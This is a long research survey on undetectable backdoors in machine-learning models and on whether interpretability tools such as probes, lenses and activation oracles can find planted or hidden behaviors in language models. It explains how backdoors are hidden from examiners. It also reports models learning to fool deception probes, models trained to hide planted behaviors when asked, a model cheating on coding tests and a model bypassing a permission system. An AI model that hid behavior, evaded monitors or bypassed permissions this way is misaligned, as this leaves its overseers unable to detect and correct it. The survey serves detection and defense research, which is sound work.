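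In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the classifier to approve any application by changing the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants, so the bank would like to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

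Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. Someone flips a coin and trains a model honestly on heads or with a backdoor on tails. An examiner who knows both training procedures, but not the key or the result of the flip, receives the model and guesses which kind it is. The examiner's advantage is again the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so an advantage of 0.10 means guessing correctly 55% of the time.

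The game has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which the examiner also sees the architecture and every weight.

Undetectability also depends on the examiner's computing power. Honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it also covers examiners with unlimited computing power. It requires the two procedures' probability distributions over weights to be close in total variation distance, the measure that Jain and Wallace used for outputs. No examiner's advantage can exceed this distance.

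Both definitions compare a backdoored model with models produced by a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models trained one way may be obvious among models trained another way.

### Any classifier, for an examiner who can only ask questions

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored copy, and no efficient examiner who can only query the two models will find an input on which they differ. The copy is therefore practically as accurate as the original.

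The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes attached to messages. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one for a new message, even if others have seen many examples. The backdoor inherits this property, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, so a bank that caught ten altered applications could not use them to make another.

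The two classifiers are an extreme case of on-data twins. Every application has a slightly altered version that triggers the backdoor, but nobody without the key can find it.

This theorem does not apply to an examiner who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such an examiner, although they think hiding it may be possible in some cases. Even an examiner who recognized the check could not produce an input that passes it, so they would have only evidence from the model's internals. Greenblatt expects such evidence to persuade few decision-makers.

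### Reading the weights of a one-layer network

In the second theorem, the examiner has the weights and the training data, but the theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks trained with a method called random Fourier features, in which the only hidden layer consists of random numbers that never change and training sets only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can choose numbers that look random to every efficient examiner but come with a key. Whoever has the key can flip the network's answer to any input by changing a small part of that input. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons.

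Each result assumes that a certain problem cannot be solved efficiently. For random Fourier features, the problem is to find short vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether a set of random points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. An examiner who could reliably detect the backdoor could use the same method to solve the corresponding problem.

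The trainer in these results follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The company could therefore prove to the bank that it ran the right algorithm and still deliver a backdoored classifier.

These backdoors have weaknesses, however. Someone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on any other input. The key for the Fourier version may also be of little use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same attack must work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. An applicant could therefore fool the honest classifier without paying anyone.

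Most networks used in practice also go through many steps of training after their weights are randomly initialized. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training, and they call the construction a proof of concept.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to deep networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers obfuscate every network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program into code that is very hard to understand but does the same thing at a comparable speed. Developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

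The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient examiner can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from, even with full white-box access. A backdoored network differs from the clean one on some inputs, so the proof also needs one-way functions. If both exist, no efficient examiner can distinguish an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one. This backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the earlier white-box ones. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

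Cryptographers have candidate methods for this kind of obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". The comparison with honest models is also unusual, because the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits of logic gates too. As long as honest developers don't release such networks, an overseer who receives one has good reason to reject it without looking for a backdoor.

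In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend computational white-box undetectability to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, but they compare the backdoored classifier with clean versions that have random noise added to their weights.

### A secret about an ordinary network

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical result for deep networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must reduce the n input numbers to m numbers, with m smaller than n, by multiplying them by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training must leave that matrix unchanged. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

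This backdoor also differs from the one in the loan example, where a tiny change to the input flips the answer. Here, the trainer can use the secret to turn any input into a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs colliding. Collisions could do harm in a system that has to tell things apart, for example if a face recognizer treated two people as one.

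The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The strength of the backdoor is the smallest output difference that an efficient attacker without the secret can achieve, divided by the largest one the trainer has to accept. Any strength above 1 means that the secret is useful. The theorem guarantees a strength of roughly

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

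where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. This part assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, but the bound on the total variation distance needs no such assumption.

Suppose the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is about 0.1, so no examiner could win the game much more than 55% of the time. The strength is about 10²⁷ before the distortion. At a common setting of the non-linear step, each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100, so about 10 million would still remain after ten layers.

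An efficient test comes close to the best possible advantage by summing the squares of the first layer's weights, which is slightly lower on average in a backdoored network. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the expected sum is about 1,000,000 in a network without a backdoor and about 100 lower in a backdoored one, but it varies by about 1,400 from one network to the next. The test's advantage on a single network is therefore only about 0.03. If a trainer put an independent backdoor in each of several thousand networks, an auditor with access to all of them could probably find the pattern by combining these small differences.

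Honestly trained networks also contain colliding inputs. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill 100 places with +1 or −1, so a layer that compresses them all into 10 numbers must send some of them to almost the same point. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody can find these collisions efficiently, but a malicious trainer already knows one.

A total variation distance of 0.1 also means that one could pair up the possible results of honest and malicious training so that the weights are identical in 90% of the pairs. Each of those pairs is the same network twice, so its members don't count as twins. A white-box tool that gives both the same reading hasn't missed anything inside the network, since the only difference is in what the trainer knows. For the networks with random Fourier features, however, malicious training does draw the weights from a different distribution, and an examiner with unlimited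 time could detect the difference.

A developer could also use the secret honestly, by revealing a collision to prove who trained the network, since nobody else could have found one.

### The experiment and the theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small gray images of clothing. They trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A simple classifier that used these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In their illustration, the lists for a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it were much closer together than the lists for the original picture and a different ankle boot.

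The experiment shows that such networks can do a useful task, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantees. Its first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57. A distance that large would let an examiner win the game up to 79% of the time. Even without any distortion, the formula for the strength gives about 0.02, far below 1. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants, but they suggest the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network of this size. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the actual distance for future work.

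Another experiment tested how hard it is to find collisions in a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted collision produced an output difference of between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smallest difference found by three search algorithms was between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the weights.

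These backdoors are much stronger than the theorem allows for networks of that size. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner with unlimited computing power might detect them. They think it plausible that no efficient examiner could, but they haven't proved it. For networks of modest size, an attacker may therefore have to choose between a backdoor with a statistical guarantee of undetectability and one strong enough to matter.

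### How safe are the assumptions?

One-way functions can exist only if P and NP are different, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Whether P and NP differ is still unknown, and the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, another hardness assumption, is false. Researchers had derived many results from this hypothesis since 1999, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The backdoor theorems rely on different assumptions, but they too are guaranteed to hold only if their assumptions are true.

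A month later, Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude had found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The attack works only on structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. The white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues rely on unstructured lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that other results from the same project strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The assumption behind these backdoors therefore now looks somewhat safer.

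An overseer shouldn't hope that these lattice problems turn out to be efficiently solvable. If they did, the proof that outsiders can't find collisions would no longer hold, and outsiders might be able to find collisions in honest networks as well.

### What the theorems rule out

If the theorems' assumptions hold, no efficient tool can detect backdoors in every kind of network, even with full access to the weights. On the pairs of honest and backdoored networks in these theorems, an efficient tool must flag the two about equally often. A tool that catches 90% of the backdoored networks will therefore also flag about 90% of the honest ones.

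The same argument applies to certificates of robustness, which are meant to guarantee that no small change to an input will alter the answer. Suppose someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the perfectly robust classifiers that a training method produces. An efficient test that passed the robust classifiers and failed the backdoored ones would tell them apart, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. Any efficient test must therefore either pass some classifiers that anyone with the key can fool or fail some that are perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this holds for any robust training method, including future ones, provided that it allows such a backdoor.

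They conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which goes further than their theorems. Their result for all classifiers applies only when the examiner lacks the weights. When the examiner has the weights, they prove undetectability only for two types of one-layer network. Later theorems cover more cases, but each requires obfuscation, a random first layer or a noisy reference model. None of these theorems, early or late, shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large language model that a developer trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. They also don't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are hard to find, since a tool can fail on a cryptographic backdoor and still catch cruder ones.

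The examiner in these proofs sees only the finished model, but a regulator or a large customer could demand access to the training run. With cryptographic methods, a company can prove that it ran a given algorithm correctly without the customer having to repeat the work. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, that the company could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case only one server needs to be honest.

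In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the customer could prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers for the first layer. The trainer would then have to search for collisions like everyone else.

Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training itself. They also work only if the customer can specify the training procedure in advance. A bank that hires a company for its expertise wants the company to choose the procedure, so there is no agreed procedure to check the work against.

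### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that training a model a little further can completely fail to disrupt a backdoor. For every network, there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same outputs and whose weights gradient descent never changes, whatever the training objective. Such a network would be easy to notice, however, because finetuning would have no effect on it. By contrast, the fragile models of Bakman and colleagues misbehave after a single training step.

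Another method is smoothing, which replaces the model's answer to an input with the average of its answers to randomly altered copies of that input. Similar inputs then get nearly the same answer, so a small secret change can no longer flip the answer. The defender has to average over a wider range than the secret change covers, but a wider range makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the range can plan for a larger change.

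Smoothing also fails against a different kind of backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a malicious company. The company might sell small changes to filings, such as a different spelling of an address, that make a fraudulent filing pass. Smoothing can help with that. But the company might instead build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass. The company can make the detector give the wrong answer for every filing that resembles a listed person's, so averaging its answers over similar filings will also give the wrong answer.

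Their own method runs the model on random inputs that look like ordinary data, where an accurate model is usually right, and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input. They illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute 3 + 4 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 5. The user then asks the program for 3 + 5, which is 8, then 4 − 5, which is −1, and finally 8 + (−1), which is 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different random numbers, the most common result is right about 99% of the time, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 wrong.

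The errors in this example are scattered at random, but a malicious developer would not place them that way. For deliberate tampering, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work if the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, which can be a linear function, a polynomial or a function of only a few of the inputs. The defender needs only black-box access to the model and makes no assumptions about it that they can't check. The cleaned-up answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

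The condition that the correct answers follow a simple rule is a serious limit. The paper proves that no method of this kind can work for every task, and nobody knows a simple rule for what a language model should write. People also have less need for a large neural network when such a rule exists. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day protect real models.

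In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different game, in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending against backdoors in a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning functions from that class. If the defender must be efficient, defense is easier than learning, so it can succeed for some functions that can't be learned efficiently from examples. Efficient defense becomes impossible when the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so an overseer can't count on an efficient defense that works for all such networks. This doesn't mean that ordinary training produces networks that resemble obfuscated programs.

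### Could a model hide behavior this way without a designer?

Overseers worry about both malicious developers and models that acquire unwanted behavior by accident during training. The theorems are much less worrying in the second case.

The collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues describe arise even when nobody designs them, but in an honest network nobody knows where they are, so nobody can use them. A hidden behavior is dangerous only if something triggers it, and the inputs that trigger a cryptographic backdoor almost never occur unless someone with the key creates them.

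Training would also have to build the cryptographic mechanism. Bogdanov and colleagues stress that cryptographic functions nearly always result from careful design, and that minor changes can destroy their security. Most rely on rigid arithmetic that neural networks don't easily express or learn from noisy data. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but an almost correct signature check is useless, so little guides training toward a correct one. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it remarkable that a random first layer contains a hard problem at all, and even there the trainer has to tamper with the random numbers to learn a solution.

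A model could still learn to react to a particular year or to signs that it is being tested, but these theorems give no reason to think such triggers are infeasible to find, especially for someone who has the model's weights.

But the deliberate designer doesn't have to be the company that releases the model. An employee who controlled the random number generator could plant the backdoors that depend only on random numbers, and so could an AI agent that a developer had put in charge of the training run.

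## Do probes and other internal tools work on language models matched in behavior?

Two models that behave exactly the same get the same score on every behavioral test, but a tool that reads their activations can give different results for each. Whether that difference means anything depends on the tool and on how the models differ.

### What a probe carries from one twin to another

For the input (3, 2), the small network from the first section has hidden values of (3, 2) and its rescaled twin has (30, 0.2), but both output 5. An alarm set to go off when the first hidden value exceeds 10 would go off for the twin but would not go off for the original, and an auditor who trusted it would mistake a difference in scale for a warning sign.

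Retraining solves this problem for linear probes. A linear probe multiplies the hidden values h by weights w, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. When the hidden values become Ah, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the same total for every input, because A⁻¹ cancels A. (The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) For example, a probe with the weights (1, −1) and a threshold of zero checks whether the original network's first input is larger than its second. For the input (2, 3), its total is 2 − 3 = −1. The twin's hidden values for that input are (20, 0.3), so the old weights give 19.7, wrongly indicating that the first input is larger. The matching weights for the twin are (0.1, −10), which give the correct total, 0.1 × 20 − 10 × 0.3 = −1.

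The probe doesn't work on the twin, even though the twin contains the same information. To recover that information, the auditor needs either the matrix A or labeled examples to train a new probe. A new probe may differ slightly from the ideal one, because training software usually penalizes large weights. In this example, the probe's squared weights add up to 100.01 for the twin and 2 for the original. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so a probe retrained on a rotated language model should work as well as the old one did on the original.

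Even a retrained probe shows only that the activations contain information about a property, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could read the idle neuron in the mixed network from the first section. Probes also found information in versions of BERT with random weights.

McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that a language model can learn to make probes for properties such as deception much less reliable while keeping its outward behavior the same.

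### Turning activations into words

A probe tests for a property the auditor has already thought of. To find a behavior nobody has guessed, researchers use tools that turn activations into words. Szablewski and colleagues compared four of these tools.

Two of these tools are called lenses. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step to the list at an earlier layer. If "submarine" ranks near the top while the model is processing a text about gardening, an auditor has a clue that the model may be representing something the text doesn't mention. Earlier layers may represent the same thing differently from the last layer, so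 the Jacobian lens first multiplies the list by a matrix of average gradients, which estimates how a small change at the earlier layer would affect the last layer. At the last layer, the two lenses are identical.

Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the vector represents. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language.

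An auditor can also apply all four tools to the difference between two models' activations. The auditor runs the same text through the model and a reference model, usually the version from before the suspicious training, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The result should mostly reflect what the training changed.

The logit lens would still work on a rotated copy of a model, because the copy's final matrix undoes the rotation. An oracle trained on the original's activations would not have learned to interpret the copy's. Subtracting the original's activations from the copy's would give a misleading result, unless the auditor first estimated the rotation by running both models on the same text. The experiments on language models don't test these predictions, because they use models that match only in how often they show a behavior, or that were not matched at all.

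### Equal rates, unequal readings

Szablewski and colleagues planted the three quirks from the first section: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. The false beliefs included the ideas that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

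The seven training methods used three kinds of data: conversations in which the model shows the quirk; invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that treat the quirk as a fact; and pairs of replies, one with the quirk and one without. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the pairs to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Six of the methods each used one kind of data, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

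The seventh method, integrated DPO, imitates how a quirk might arise in ordinary development. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with the quirk added to less than 2.5% of about 378,000 examples. They trained 61 models in total across both base models, including repeated runs and some extra versions.

They measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 held-out prompts about the relevant topic. Among the main OLMo models, the Italian-food quirk appeared in 9% to 15% of replies and the submarine quirk in 75% to 81%. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in at most 1% of replies.

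The tools had to work without prompts about the quirk. For oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the quirk guessed it from the tool's output, and another model graded the guess. The lenses had an easier test, in which a judge that knew the quirk picked out the relevant words among the 100 most probable and added up their probabilities to get the score. A high lens score shows that a clue was present, but not that an auditor would have noticed it.

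The table gives the logit lens scores for five OLMo models with the submarine quirk, based on differences from the reference model.

| Training method | Replies with the quirk | Score at last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
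| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The models mention submarines about equally often, but at the last layer the highest score is 20 times the lowest. The model with the highest score there has the lowest score one layer earlier. If an evaluator tested the lens on only one model and one layer, their conclusion about it could depend heavily on which ones they chose.

The ranking of the training methods also varied across quirks and between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent result was that models trained with integrated DPO were among the hardest to read. They had essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering for every quirk and both base models, though the logit lens was an exception for Italian food. With oracles, the guesser identified the quirk 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all trained models.

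These are unlikely to be lucky guesses. To estimate how often the oracles would seem to succeed by accident, the researchers applied the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk. The resulting upper bounds on the accidental success rate were between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at the other.

### Mixing, copying and retraining

An earlier study found that mixing even a little unrelated text into the training data made quirks harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in much more and got inconsistent results. Across eight comparisons with oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four.

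The source of the training data also mattered. The researchers trained a second set of submarine models on synthetic data instead of rewritten examples from existing datasets, and these models were generally harder to interpret. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which the tools rarely detected anyway.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a student model learns from another model's outputs. The researchers trained 96 students, most on replies from the 61 models and some on replies from a model prompted to show a quirk. OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students from OLMo teachers, because traits can pass between models with the same base through hidden signals in the data.

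Students of the trained models showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the guesser identified the quirk from the oracle's descriptions only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on conversations, 21.7% when it had been trained on documents and 5.6% when it had been trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on unnatural text leaves a signature in the teacher's activations. The student is trained only on the teacher's replies, which are mostly in the teacher's ordinary style, so it may learn the quirk without the signature. They did not test this explanation directly.

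If the explanation is right, many published successes of internal tools may have come from the signature. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of such a signature in the baking models. They averaged the difference in activations between each model and its reference over the first few tokens of ordinary web text, then converted it into words. For the two models trained on documents, between 22% and 26% of the words, including "Cooking" and "recipe", were relevant to the quirk, compared with almost none for the other five baking models.

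Having a reference model made a big difference. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the OLMo models alone, no score exceeded 0.1% at any layer they tested. A model's developer usually has earlier versions to compare it with, but an outside auditor may not. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on twelve Gemma models, and only one scored above the level expected from noise.

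### What a matched rate leaves open

The experiment is limited because the quirks are harmless and models with a billion parameters may be too small for behaviors like strategic deception. Models with matched rates can also still differ in other ways, so differences between the tools' scores could come from something other than how the training stored the quirk.

Wang and colleagues checked this by testing 19 of the OLMo models on general knowledge and ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade replies, the base model scored 5.34 and the baking models scored between 3.85 and 5.59. The 3.85 came from the model trained on conversations mixed with unrelated data. It had become noticeably worse at chatting, although mixing is supposed to make such models more realistic.

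The logit lens worked better on the models that had stayed closer to normal than on the more damaged ones. When Wang and colleagues applied it without a reference model, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge and 0.61 with their chat quality. Oracle scores had no clear relationship with either. But the lens scores without a reference model were all tiny in the original study, so these correlations are based on small differences. The type of training also explains most of the pattern, since the models trained with DPO did better on general knowledge, chat quality and the lens.

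Another result from Wang and colleagues shows that such correlations can be misleading. In 80 of the models from *Pando*, which follow hidden decision rules, agents recovered the rules more accurately when the model had higher capability scores. This was also true of an agent that saw only ten of the model's answers and never interacted with the model, so that agent's success can't have depended on how well the model chats. The correlation arose because some rules were simpler than others. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model. Once the researchers controlled for the simplicity of the rule, no significant correlation remained.

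They also retrained models with DPO, keeping the rules the same. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. This is better evidence of a real connection, though it is still a correlation.

Wang and colleagues then trained their own models to answer medical questions with biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models, with and without three internal tools. All three tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering the model toward honesty made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Two models can therefore choose the biased answer equally often, yet an auditor who asks them to explain themselves may find the bias more easily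 in one than in the other.

Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the trained model's weights with the base model's to make models that match more closely. In one example, keeping 80% of the weight change from training left the biased behavior about as common as before and moved the other measures closer to the base model's. Future tests of internal tools could match models on these measures as well as on the rate of the planted behavior.

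### Do the tools help an auditor?

A tool can produce a relevant clue without helping anyone reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on much larger models, all based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. One model gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally.

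The researchers trained four models for each of the 14 behaviors, making 56 in total. They planted the behavior with either conversations or documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess when asked. One method had the model imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the other, called KTO, also penalized replies that confessed.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

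With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. When another language model generated many varied inputs for the agent, success rose to 58.0% with a tool that had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% with one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that chose the opening words of its reply. These tools made no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

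The five internal tools helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the weaker method, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, average success stayed at about 34%. On the models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the agent's success by about 4 percentage points. Steering toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

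For individual behaviors, an internal tool could still make a large difference. With one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone, 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favored Anthropic's researchers. When made to write the user's next message, that model often invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated them.

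Sheshadri and colleagues looked at why good clues didn't always lead to success. Sometimes the agent misunderstood them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases the tool misled the agent. Steering models toward honesty often made them admit to bad behavior they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating it.

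Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations, but this comparison is weaker than the one between tools. Szablewski and colleagues point out that nobody matched the AuditBench models in how often they show their behaviors, so some may be easier to audit only because they misbehave more often. The comparison between tools avoids this problem because the agent uses each tool on the same set of models.

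All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. The agent had ten guesses per investigation and could succeed even if nine were wrong. A real auditor who reported ten possible problems for every model would quickly lose people's trust.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, researchers had trained the behavior into the model. *Would this change your answer?* examined unusual behaviors that ordinary language models already had. Its pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and uses another language model to pick out surprising replies. An agent then edits the prompt in different ways and collects 30 new replies to each version to see whether the behavior changes.

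For example, Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

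The researchers used such experiments to test internal tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. Half the edits had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and the other half by at most 15. In some runs, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

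None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, the researchers tried different settings on 1,294 edits and measured the change in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edit that mattered gets a higher estimate than one that didn't. AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Results were similar on a second model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help.

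Opus did use the tools' output. In the randomNum example, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus predict that the names mattered. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled Opus, and these losses offset the gains.

The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but both were already in the conversation given to Opus. It needed evidence of whether one caused the other. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6%. This supports the earlier point about probes, that reading a concept from the activations doesn't show that it drives the answer. The information about causes may be missing from the activations, or current tools may not be able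 to extract it.

The contrast with planted behaviors also makes sense. Training a model on a narrow quirk can make it represent a concept such as submarines in an unrelated conversation, and an auditor can notice that the concept doesn't belong there. In the randomNum example, no concept was out of place, because the names "max" and "min" were in the prompt and any model reading it would represent them.

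Some researchers reply that internal tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. One test of this used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a strange behavior. Two older Claude models were given a description of each behavior, without its cause, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are very few, and they were selected for publication, but they suggest that a description of the behavior is often enough to come up with the right explanation.

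The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The models did this well, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior equally well, so there was no sign that the models were using information about their own internals.

The test covered only behaviors whose causes people can check by editing a prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need an internal tool. It also excluded steering and other interventions on the activations, because they could nearly run the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. In a summary of *Would this change your answer?* on Anthropic's website, the researchers add that most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes. A more complex behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer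 representation for the tools to find.

Anthropic uses similar tools in its published reports on new models. One report concluded that a model had viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. The summary points out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system if it had considered the bypass illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that these reports distinguish what the tools revealed from what anyone could have learned by reading the transcript.

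## Can backdoored copies be found in practice?

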